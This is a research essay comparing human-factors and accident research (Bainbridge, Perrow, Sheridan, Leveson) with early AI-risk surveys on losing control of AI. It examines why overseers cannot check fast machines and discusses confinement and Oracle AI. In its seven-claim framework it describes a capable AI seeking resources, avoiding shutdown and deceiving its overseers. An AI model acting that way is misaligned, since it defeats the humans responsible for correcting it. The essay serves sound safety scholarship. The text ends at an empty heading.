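# Human-factors and accident research as an early literature on AI loss of control

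## Four safety researchers and the AI loss-of-control argument

In an automated chemical plant or power station, a computer controls the temperatures, pressures and flows while a human operator watches from a control room. The operator has little to do while the plant runs normally. If the computer fails, or a situation arises that its designers did not plan for, the operator has to notice, work out what has gone wrong, and either take over the controls or call someone more experienced. From the 1960s on, as computers spread into control rooms and cockpits, researchers studied how well people can do this job, and many of their findings were discouraging.

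Mostly since about 2000, a separate group of writers has worried about a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which people give an AI system work, monitor it, and expect to be able to correct it or switch it off. These writers fear that people will lose that ability. Early surveys of catastrophic AI risk, published between about 2002 and 2015, drew little on the older research, even though the two groups seem to describe some of the same problems. Judging how much the older researchers had already worked out requires a close comparison, and four of them are especially important to it.

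Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make its operator's problems worse.

In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, began studying people who direct machines through a computer, often from a distance. He gave his fullest account of this work in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992).

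In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) argued that a major accident is almost inevitable in some high-risk systems, whatever safety measures people add. The book first appeared in 1984, and its central case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who later moved to aeronautics at MIT, has studied accidents in software-dependent systems since the 1980s. Her main books are *Safeware* (1995) and *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

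Bainbridge and Sheridan worked in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines to fit them. The field remains relevant as automation increases. Bainbridge began from an observation that Bibby and colleagues had made in 1975: even a highly automated system, such as an electric power network, needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve it.

Leveson's field is system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions. By contrast, engineers can measure reliability one part at a time. A valve that opens every time the computer sends the signal is reliable, but if the computer sends the signal at the wrong moment, the plant is still unsafe, and no test of the valve will reveal the problem. Perrow, a sociologist of organizations, belonged to neither field but also studied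 whole systems.

"Loss of control" here means a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that is causing harm. If a program does damage but its owner can switch it off, that is an accident or misuse. If nobody can switch a program off but it does no harm, people have taken a serious risk but have not lost control in this sense. The definition allows for different ways of losing control. People might have stopped paying attention or forgotten how to do the work themselves, or the system might have resisted them. Requiring the machine to work against its overseers would exclude most of the older research from the comparison. A much wider definition that counted every malfunction would include the work of almost any engineer since the steam age.

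### The seven claims

Writers on AI risk have made the loss-of-control argument in many ways, and not all from the same premises. This section divides it into seven claims for comparison.

1. People hand decisions to machines because the machines do better. Nobody has to force the change. If a program finds faults or approves loans more accurately than the staff do, an organization that keeps the decision with its staff pays for it in errors and money, and each further step looks sensible on its own.

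2. Overseers cannot check the machine or step in soon enough. The machine may act too fast, or the overseer may lack the attention, practice or information to tell a good decision from a bad one.

3. The machine's workings are too opaque to predict. This differs from claim 2 because more time would not solve it. Developers train a modern AI system on data and do not write out its rules, so even a patient expert may be unable to say what it will do in a situation it has not met before.

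4. Small faults combine and spread before anyone can stop them. A false reading in one program might set off automatic orders in a second and a shutdown in a third. Each of these faults would be minor if it occurred alone.

5. The machine does what people told it to do, and the instruction was wrong. Here nothing breaks. A program with orders to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by striking patients off it.

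6. A capable machine seeks resources, avoids shutdown and deceives its overseers. The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach once someone has switched the machine off. Resources and staying switched on are therefore instrumental subgoals: useful for almost any goal, whatever the designers had in mind. Deception becomes useful too if the overseers would otherwise step in.

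7. The loss is worldwide and permanent, perhaps hastened by self-improvement. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, their abilities could grow faster than people can respond.

Claims 1 to 3 explain why people might become unable to correct a machine, and claims 4 and 5 explain how a machine might do harm. In all five, people can lose control even if the machine does not resist correction. In claim 6, the machine's own behavior defeats the check. Claim 7 concerns the size of the outcome and does not strictly depend on claim 6. People might come to rely on AI in so many places, and lose so much of the skill to manage without it, that they could not go back even if no system ever resisted them.

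A person can accept the first five claims and doubt the last two, and would then expect serious accidents with AI but not a permanent, global catastrophe. Because the claims can be accepted separately, there is also no single yes-or-no answer to whether the safety researchers anticipated the argument. A researcher could have anticipated the second claim decades early and contributed nothing on the sixth.

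### How to judge anticipation

Anyone who looks for forerunners will find them. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead remarked that everything important has already been said by somebody who did not discover it. An old sentence can look prophetic to a reader who knows what came later, even though its author meant something much more limited.

In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Robert Merton, a Columbia University sociologist who studied how science develops, distinguished prediscovery from adumbration. In a prediscovery, the earlier writer had essentially the same idea as the later one. In an adumbration, the earlier writer only dimly foreshadowed the later idea and drew almost none of its implications. Merton used "adumbrationism" for the habit of hunting for such resemblances and presenting them as prediscoveries. He used "anticipation" for cases in between, where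 the ideas partly overlap. Below, "anticipation" has a stricter meaning, close to Merton's prediscovery: an earlier text states the same mechanism and draws the same conclusion, and readers don't need hindsight to see it.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. When part of a plant begins to fail, the controller compensates, so the readings stay close to normal and the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control. The passage is good evidence that Bainbridge understood claim 2, since it gives a reason why an overseer steps in too late. At best it faintly foreshadows claim 6, although a reader could mistake the camouflage for a machine deceiving its overseers. The controller is only correcting a variable, as it is meant to do. It has no representation of the operator and would behave the same if the control room were empty.

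A later writer may repeat an earlier one without copying or being careless. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people made similar discoveries independently. Some were nearly simultaneous, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeated a discovery made years before. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 examples. Merton noted that people also kept rediscovering the theory of multiple discovery without developing it further, and he traced some of its ingredients back 350 years to Francis Bacon. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people turn their attention to the problem. On this account, it would not be very surprising if people thinking hard about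 AI oversight reached conclusions that others had already reached about the oversight of nuclear plants.

Merton also rejected the assumption that a discovery enters science as soon as somebody makes it. He observed that a published finding often goes unnoticed among the mass of other information, and someone has to report it again. Repetition improves the chance that other people will notice the idea. It also lends the idea some support, though only some, since, as Merton conceded, independent researchers have occasionally arrived at the same error.

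Merton had little interest in who said a thing first, and that is a minor issue here too. It matters more whether the older literature contained something the later writers lacked and could have used, such as an experiment or a remedy that had already failed. The best model for judging this comes from medicine.

### Two literatures that do not meet

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge". Two groups of researchers may each publish half of an argument, but if nobody reads both halves, the conclusion stays undiscovered.

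Swanson's first example linked dietary fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. One set of articles showed that fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, including making it less thick. Another set reported that patients with Raynaud's disease may have abnormally thick blood, and that changes like these might help them. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's disease and found that their citations did not reflect the logical connection between them. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which nobody had proposed in print.

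Medical researchers then tested the idea. In a letter to a journal, Swanson described a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 people with the disease, conducted at Albany Medical College and reported in 1988. The researchers concluded that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) later replicated Swanson's literature search and found the same connection.

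Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, defined the idea more exactly. They called two literatures complementary if together they yield useful information that neither yields alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other article cites them together. By then the pair had seven examples, and in two of these the literatures did interact. In one, researchers already had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link, absent from the existing discussion, which suggested that it could also make patients' thinking worse. A few citations between two fields are therefore weak evidence that researchers in either field have learned what is known in the other.

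The safety research and the AI-risk literature could fit this pattern if each supplied one step of the argument. Safety researchers might have shown that people who watch a reliable machine lose attention and practice, and AI-risk writers might have argued that if overseers are inattentive and unskilled, nobody will correct a harmful AI system in time. If both literatures made the whole argument, this would instead be a case of what Merton called multiple discovery, and a reader of one would gain less from the other.

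The older work was publicly available. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three technology-dependent areas. They found that machines had become faster and more reliable, but that Bainbridge's ironies remained and cloud computing had added new ones. Their paper came out while the early surveys of AI risk were still appearing. Perrow's ideas had meanwhile spread to medicine, where a US government website on patient safety recommends his case studies for what they show about how hospitals can fail.

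Swanson and Smalheiser attributed gaps of this kind to specialization. As science grows, researchers divide into specialties small enough for one person to follow. The number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the literature does, and most go unexamined without anyone having decided to ignore them. Merton's 1963 paper offers another possible explanation. He suspected that social scientists had neglected multiple discoveries, even though the facts were easy to find, because of "resistance", a motivated neglect of something painful. Missing citations alone cannot show which explanation is right. As Swanson and Smalheiser acknowledged, the printed record shows what people published, and one can only guess what they privately knew or considered.

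They were also careful to say that a chain of this sort can point to a connection worth investigating but does not prove one. The fish-oil argument worked because blood viscosity meant the same thing in both sets of articles. An operator at a control panel and an engineer responsible for an AI system may differ more, so a link that holds for the operator may not hold for the engineer.

### Three tests

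Comparing an older text with one of the seven claims therefore involves three tests.

The older writer must describe the same chain of causes, not just a similar result. Two accounts may both end with an overseer who acts too late, but in one the overseer has lost concentration and in the other the machine has hidden what it is doing. These causes call for different remedies. Better displays might help a distracted overseer but might do nothing against a machine that controls what the displays show.

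The older writer must also have drawn the same conclusion. An engineer who finds that operators stop paying attention may conclude that they need more training, while an AI-risk writer may take the same finding as a reason not to rely on human oversight at all. In that case the engineer has supplied evidence for the later argument without making it. To guard against hindsight, one can ask whether a reader of the time who had never heard of AI risk would have taken the same warning from the text.

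The safety researchers wrote mainly about particular plants, aircraft and organizations, while the loss-of-control argument extends to the whole world. A text that has the same mechanism and conclusion as the argument anticipates it only for the kind of system its author had in view, unless the reasoning carries over to larger ones. After a terrible accident at one reactor, for example, people elsewhere may still be able to shut down similar reactors, investigate and change the rules. A difference in scope limits how far the older writer anticipated claims 1 to 5, but it rules out anticipation of claim 7, because that claim is about scope.

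## What the early AI-risk surveys included and left out

The reference lists of two of the early AI-risk surveys contain nothing by Bainbridge, Sheridan, Perrow or Leveson. A reference list doesn't show whether the compiler considered a missing work and left it out or never came across it. Every survey has a search boundary, the compiler's often unwritten rule about what kind of work to look for and what to count. In the first survey, that boundary is enough to explain the omissions. They are more puzzling in the second, which ranges widely over other fields.

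### Muehlhauser's bibliography

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on dangers from advanced AI, compiled a bibliography of AI risk. He first posted *AI risk bibliography (draft)* and asked readers what was missing. With some exceptions among the earliest sources, the draft included only sources that analyzed AI risk at length and discussed either how likely the risk was or what people might do about it. This rule excluded most work on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make morally acceptable choices. Such work qualified only if it explicitly discussed AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The finished *AI Risk Bibliography 2012* kept the same rule, defined AI risk as events that could end human civilization, and had 89 entries.

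The draft has 82, and most of them are recent.

| Period | Entries in the draft | Main works of the four safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | 5 | – |
| 1980s | 3 | Bainbridge (1983), Perrow (1984) |
| 1990s | 6 | Sheridan (1992), Leveson (1995) |
| 2000s | 36 | – |
| 2010 to 2012, and forthcoming | 32 | Leveson (2011) |

Only eight entries date from before 1990, and the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote four of them. The draft has five entries from 1983 to 1995, the years in which *Ironies of Automation*, *Normal Accidents*, *Telerobotics* and *Safeware* came out. They are Marvin Minsky's afterword to a science-fiction novel, Hans Moravec's book on the future of robots, a chapter from Daniel Crevier's history of AI, Vernor Vinge's essay on the "technological singularity", and an article by Robin Hanson on a future in which people can copy human minds onto computers.

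The entries also come from a fairly small circle. Five writers (Nick Bostrom, Ben Goertzel, John Storrs Hall, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky) wrote or co-wrote 28 of the 82. Five outlets account for 27: the Singularity Institute itself with eight, a conference series on artificial general intelligence with six, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with five, and an online journal called *Dynamical Psychology* and a forthcoming book on the singularity with four each. Most of the rest is philosophy and AI, with some economics and a little law. No entry comes from a journal of human factors, reliability engineering or accident research.

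A compiler who applied the inclusion rule carefully would have had to leave out both *Ironies of Automation* and *Normal Accidents* because of their topics, however much their reasoning overlapped with that of the listed works. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial plants and does not concern threats to civilization, while *Normal Accidents* is about catastrophe but not AI. Academic standing had little to do with it, since Muehlhauser listed four unpublished manuscripts and a blog post, and Bainbridge's article appeared in an established engineering journal.

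The rule does not explain every gap. The draft omits *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published in *Science* in 1960. The paper is one of the best-known early warnings about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and the exception for early sources would have covered it even if Muehlhauser had thought it too brief. The draft also omits Alan Turing's 1951 lecture on intelligent machinery.

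Muehlhauser's request for corrections could help with gaps like these, since a reader who knew Wiener's article would see that it met the rule for inclusion and could write in. But a reader who knew Bainbridge's article would see that it did not qualify and probably say nothing. Asking readers for omissions can therefore turn up missing works that fit the rule, but it tends to reinforce the rule's exclusions.

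Muehlhauser included some works on ethics and social policy that lie near the edge of the subject. Among them are *Moral Machines*, a general book on machine ethics by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen; a 1974 philosophy article by Laszlo Versenyi on whether robots can be moral; and an article by the social scientist Perri 6 on accountability and power in the regulation of AI. On the engineering side, the closest entry is *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, which clearly qualifies because its topic is advanced AI.

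### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also wrote a much longer survey with Kaj Sotala, a former researcher at the Singularity Institute. By 2013 the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it published the survey itself because 60 pages was too long for a journal. In its announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, MIRI recommended the survey to both researchers and complete newcomers.

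*Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, eventually published *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), which ran to 33 pages and listed 314 references. In the acknowledgments, Sotala and Yampolskiy thanked Muehlhauser for extensive help throughout the writing, along with several users of LessWrong, the online forum where Muehlhauser had posted the draft bibliography. The two surveys, which missed the same books, were therefore not independent searches.

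They collected proposals for dealing with a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sorted them into three groups: actions by society, constraints on an AGI from outside, and constraints in its internal design. They defined AGI as AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones, and a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The older safety research falls outside both definitions, because a plant controller does only one job and no industrial accident has killed anything like ten million people.

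Sotala and Yampolskiy stated one exclusion in a footnote. They observed that one community working on automated moral decisions focused on advanced AGI, while another, machine ethics, focused mostly on immediate applications. They cited machine ethics only where it seemed relevant and left out papers that seemed too focused on "narrow" AI, which handles a limited range of tasks. They also left out most work on the ethics of military machines, which they regarded as a constrained special case.

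This footnote is only about machine ethics, so it doesn't explain why the safety researchers are missing, even though they studied narrow machines such as chemical plant controllers. In it, Sotala and Yampolskiy neither mention human factors or accident research nor argue that either field was too narrow. They do record a suggestion, made in two of Yampolskiy's own papers, that the study of AGI ethics might be renamed "AI safety engineering", which would have linked it by name to Leveson's field.

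Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited work from outside AI, including studies of the treatment of psychopathy, cochlear implants, and how images of thin people in the media affect body satisfaction. They also cited a chapter on brainwashing in new religious movements. They used an astronomer's estimates of asteroid impacts to argue that an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve study. To show how quickly software can spread, they cited research on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Of the 314 references, 27 date from before 1990, including a 1973 note by Butler Lampson on how to stop a computer program from leaking information. A correction in May 2015 revised parts of the list but added nothing by the four safety researchers.

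The list covers so many distant fields that a strict rule about subject matter cannot fully explain the selection. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not describe how they searched, but a better guess is that they followed the proposals they were reviewing. For example, a proposal to model an AGI on the human mind would have been a reason to look at how people behave when they gain power, and the list includes several psychological studies of power. They might also have covered the supervision of ordinary automation if a proposal had led them to it.

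Several of the references come close to human-factors and accident research. *Beyond Asimov* (2009), by the roboticist Robin Murphy and the prominent human-factors researcher David Woods, is about the responsible use of robots. Another reference, by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, concerns human agency and the design of computer systems. The list also includes the official US report on the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in May 2010. Citing Murphy and Woods gave the AI-risk literature some contact with human-factors research, but a single article about robots would not have told a reader much about the decades of research on pilots and plant operators.

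That research would have been most useful in an early passage on why AGIs might do harm, where Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that even existing systems sometimes take harmful actions before a human supervisor can react. Their examples were the Flash Crash, a bank's computer that wrongly flags a credit card as stolen, and automatic weapons that malfunction and kill people. They added that as machines become more autonomous, people will have fewer chances to intervene in time and will have to rely on the machines to choose well. The sources they cited for that conclusion come from machine ethics. Their argument covers the part of claim 2 of the loss-of-control argument that deals with speed.

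Sotala and Yampolskiy go straight from the observation that supervisors are too slow to the need for better machines. A human-factors researcher would first have asked how long the supervisor had, what was on the screen, whether the person was out of practice, and whether a different division of work would have left enough time. The answers might still have supported their conclusion, but would have shown how far it depended on speed and how far on arrangements that people could change. Sotala and Yampolskiy used narrow systems as evidence that supervision fails, but did not cite the research on why it fails in those systems.

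### Whether the surveys called the danger new

The surveys acknowledged that others had worried about machines before, and they did not present the argument as an original discovery. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that the notion of catastrophic AGI risk "is not new" and cited four early sources: an 1863 newspaper article by the novelist Samuel Butler, Turing's 1951 lecture, Wiener's 1960 article, and a 1965 paper by Good on the first "ultraintelligent" machine. Muehlhauser's bibliography also begins with Butler. If these writers had claimed the argument as their own discovery, they would have had a stronger duty to look for earlier versions.

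The surveys mostly traced the idea back through people who had reached a similar conclusion, that intelligent machines might take over. Butler imagined machines that would develop as living things do and come to dominate humanity. Turing and Good considered what might happen once machines could outthink people. Wiener is a partial exception, because his 1960 article also discusses how slowly people react to fast machines. Bainbridge did not conclude that machines might take over, but *Ironies of Automation* shares one premise, claim 2, with the loss-of-control argument. Someone looking for earlier believers in the conclusion will find Butler, whose article offers little evidence, and miss researchers who had studied one of the premises in detail.

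The record is mixed on whether the surveys suggested that little had been written. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered their paper as a map of the field for newcomers and veterans, but they warned that the proposals they reviewed were not exhaustive. They also said they had been unable to take proper account of one important book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because it came out after they wrote the original text. MIRI was less careful when it described the 2013 report as a summary of "the extant literature" on AGI risk. That phrase is defensible if it covers only work written under the name "AGI risk", but a newcomer could easily take it to mean everything useful that anyone had written about losing control of machines.

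In Muehlhauser's *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, 68 of the 82 entries date from 2000 or later. This suggests that few people before 2000 had written at length about AI as a threat to civilization, or at least that Muehlhauser had found few. It doesn't show that hardly anyone had thought seriously about the problem. Keyword searches have the same limitation. A search for articles containing both "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk" would miss *Ironies of Automation*, where the relevant words are "automation" and "operator". Such a search could accurately count the articles that use both phrases and still badly undercount the work on the problem.

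### The case for a narrow rule, and its cost

There are good reasons to draw the boundary tightly. A bibliography is useful partly because somebody can finish it, and 82 entries is a few months' reading. If Muehlhauser had included every work that described a mechanism by which people lose control of a machine, claim 2 would have brought in much of aviation psychology, and claim 4 the sociology of accidents. Claim 5, about wrong instructions, would have added a large part of software engineering and perhaps the economics of contracts. The list would have run to thousands of works, and the few that discussed AI directly would have been hard to find.

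AI risk is also a distinct subject. The central worry in the early surveys was a machine more capable than its overseers, which might acquire resources or resist correction. Bainbridge, Sheridan, Perrow and Leveson worked mainly on systems without these abilities. Sotala and Yampolskiy described a "hard takeoff" in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, leaving little time to correct errors. A study of alarm displays would be of limited help in preparing for that. The surveys therefore lost little on claims 6 and 7 by leaving out the safety researchers.

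Both surveys also excluded much of machine ethics, a field the compilers knew well and whose researchers already wrote about intelligent machines, often in the same vocabulary. Human factors had a weaker claim to inclusion, so it would be unfair to conclude from its omission that the compilers looked down on engineers or older work.

How much the omission of human-factors research matters depends on the version of the danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy described two, a sudden takeoff and a gradual process. In the gradual one, AGIs begin as subservient tools, people rely on them more and more, and the machines make a growing share of decisions. In time they become very hard to replace, even if they stop being subservient. This process depends largely on how people and organizations behave, and safety researchers had studied its early stages in working control rooms and cockpits. Sotala and Yampolskiy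 supported their account mostly with works on economics and the automation of jobs, which explain why an employer would install the machine but contain much less on how well the remaining staff could supervise it.

The omission of this research also matters for the proposed remedies. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising medium-term proposals were regulation, merging with machines, confinement, "Oracle AI" and built-in motivational weaknesses. Confinement, which keeps an AGI in a restricted environment, and Oracle AI, which only answers questions, both rely heavily on people to judge the system's output or decide whether to act on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy recognized part of this problem, warning that people would probably release oracles from their restrictions and come to treat them as authorities. But their references included none of the four main writers on human supervision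 and accidents, so a reader who wanted to know how quickly people stop checking a reliable adviser, or whether training helps, would not have been directed to their work.

Sotala and Yampolskiy named the field of machine ethics, briefly explained why they were omitting most of it, and cited a few works as starting points. They could have done the same for human factors with a similar footnote citing Bainbridge and Perrow, which would have taken three or four lines of a 33-page paper.

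## Bainbridge on why people cannot check the machines they supervise

*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge presented the first version at an engineering conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, drawing on other researchers' studies of process plants and a few examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what people expect. Engineers automate a plant partly because they don't trust the operator, but the more advanced the automation becomes, the more the plant may depend on that operator.

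### The tasks that remain

A designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant, although the people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. Second, the operator still has to do the tasks that designers can't think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting.

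One task usually left to operators is taking over when the automatic system fails, which requires manual skill. When experienced operators bring a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and the process moves there smoothly. Beginners make it swing above and below the target. People lose this sense of how much to adjust, and when, if they don't use it, so a former expert who has been watching a computer may perform like a beginner. If the temperature then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Operators who have lost skill this way also need more of it than usual, because they take over only when something is already wrong.

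Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge's example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Lessons are a poor substitute for practice, because operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing whether they work. In 1983, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to acquire. If so, a plant could become more dangerous as its first operators retired, even after running well for years.

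Even an operator with both skill and knowledge needs a current picture of the plant. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing and work out what would probably happen next and what they would do about it. Someone who has to respond quickly to a sudden failure has no time for this and must act on very little information.

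Bainbridge cited research from 1950 indicating that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who only watches has a boring job with a lot of responsibility and no opportunity to develop the abilities it requires. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

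### An impossible task

Better training, shorter shifts and clearer displays might ease all these problems, but the paper's central argument applies even to an alert, well-practiced operator. The computer is used because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is doing the job properly.

Bainbridge reasoned that if engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person can, while considering more factors and applying more exact criteria. To verify the decision, the operator would have to repeat the work more slowly and with fewer factors, and by then the process would have moved on. So nobody can confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules.

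The operator can still ask more broadly whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, but has only human judgment to go by. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting one. A strange decision might be a fault or an improvement on what a person would have chosen. Bainbridge concluded that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

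Speed and competence both limit a person's ability to check a computer, and an example with invented numbers isolates the problem of speed. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, while a person needs three minutes to check one decision. The person can check 20 an hour, or 2% of the total. Even a perfect checker who picked decisions at random would find only about one error every five hours, while the computer made 50. During each three-minute check, the computer would also make another 50 decisions, some of which might depend on the one under review.

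Fifty checkers could keep up with the computer, though hiring them would defeat much of the purpose of automating. But suppose the checkers get 5% of these decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the computer's. They will disagree with the computer about 59 times an hour, and the computer will be right in about 50 of those cases. If the checkers always overrule the computer when they disagree, the number of wrong decisions will rise from 10 an hour to 50.

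A weaker judge can still narrow the search for mistakes. In this example, the checkers disagree with the computer on 59 of its 1,000 decisions, and those 59 include, on average, 9.5 of its 10 mistakes. The checkers can't tell which of the 59 are mistakes, so this helps only if something else, such as a slower investigation or the eventual results, can settle the disputed cases in time to prevent the harm. The checkers and the computer must also make different mistakes, because if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may agree on the wrong answer.

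Some decisions are also easier to check than to make. A person who could not draw up a timetable for a hundred trains might still be able to confirm that it doesn't put two of them on the same stretch of track at once. Bainbridge did not discuss such cases.

Bainbridge's conclusion also depends on why the company bought the computer. The safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restated the irony in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, writing that the computer could do the job "more reliably, or cheaper". If it is only cheaper, the operator may be a good judge who is short of time, and checking a sample of decisions could work reasonably well. The task is impossible in Bainbridge's full sense only when the computer's judgment is better and the operator can't recognize a good answer without being able to produce one.

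### How automatic control hides a fault

A checker can also miss a fault because the evidence doesn't appear where they are looking. For example, a controller may keep the water in a tank at a constant level. If the tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve slightly and the level stays the same. As the leak grows, the valve opens further. An operator watching the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops quickly because the leak is already large. Someone filling the tank by hand would probably have noticed that it needed more and more water.

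This is the "camouflage" that Bainbridge warned about. In the tank example, the valve's position is the warning sign, so she recommended that automatic systems also monitor variables for unusual movement. Displays can create a similar problem, because a screen perfectly suited to normal conditions may hide the early signs of abnormal ones.

Engineers of the time often counted "graceful degradation" as a human strength, meaning that people under strain tend to get gradually worse rather than stop working all at once. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should instead "fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

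### Her remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that operators must notice quickly, and alarms on the alarms if necessary, but she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse people. She rejected making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cited, the whole system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

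If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, she argued, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a pace the person can keep up with, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't find where the disagreement begins. In the illustration above, that would mean slowing the computer from 1,000 decisions an hour to 20. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) contains much the same proposal. It describes highly autonomous systems as typically too fast to monitor in real time, and suggests that designers may have to reduce the speed or scope of the systems' decisions to match what supervisors can handle. Limiting the scope could sacrifice less than slowing everything down, since the machine could still handle routine matters at full speed. Either way, the owner loses some of the benefit that justified the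 machine, so a company has a reason to refuse if its competitors don't do the same.

Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills by letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. For readers who found this laughable, she recommended simulators. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Baxter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012, describing highly skilled, well-practiced people as the last line of defense. But they worked from published and reported cases and could not determine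 how widespread the problems were.

For sudden failures, the right response depends on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight can't simply shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilize it. When a process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is wrong. When there is less time, thoroughly rehearsed responses may give the operator more. But some failures take only a few seconds, and Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurized water reactor, a common type of nuclear reactor. Such failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

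### Criticism of the human-factors approach

Hollnagel and Dekker saw an irony in human factors itself. They argued that since the psychologist Paul Fitts compared people with machines in 1951, the field has treated human variability as a defect and tried to correct it with training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, variability keeps systems running. Designers work from an idea of the job ("work-as-imagined") that always differs from what people really do ("work-as-done"), and people adapt to make up the difference. When hospitals introduced new equipment for monitoring heart-surgery patients, for example, the anesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate setup before each operation just to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Attempts to make people more uniform can remove the adaptability that such equipment depends on.

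Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism applies to some of Bainbridge's remedies, since alarms and simulator practice mostly help the operator adapt to an existing machine. But she had already recognized that operators must fill the gaps in written procedures, and she wanted training to develop general strategies for that reason. In this respect she was closer to Hollnagel and Dekker than to the approach they criticized.

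Hollnagel and Dekker also named an issue that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle", which is the common assumption that people can put a machine into a system and get only the effects they intended. It fails when the parts of the system interact. The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, is arguably an example, though Hollnagel and Dekker discussed it separately as a failure of training. Boeing added software to make the aircraft handle more like earlier models, and insisted that pilots who had flown those models needed no extra training. The pilots didn't know the software existed, so they could not prepare for it to push the nose down. Bainbridge came close to this point in 1983, when she wrote that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. She also complained that lists dividing the work between people and machines ignored how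 the two would work together.

Hollnagel and Dekker recommended asking workers how they do the job and what gets in their way. The answers could reveal that an operator has no time to check anything, or has found a workaround the designer never imagined. Hollnagel and Dekker gave examples to support their approach but did not measure whether it prevents more accidents than training or better displays. Their approach also leaves the impossible task unsolved, because an adaptable operator may cope better in an emergency but will still be slower than the computer and may still be a worse judge of its decisions.

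### Oracle AI and claim 2

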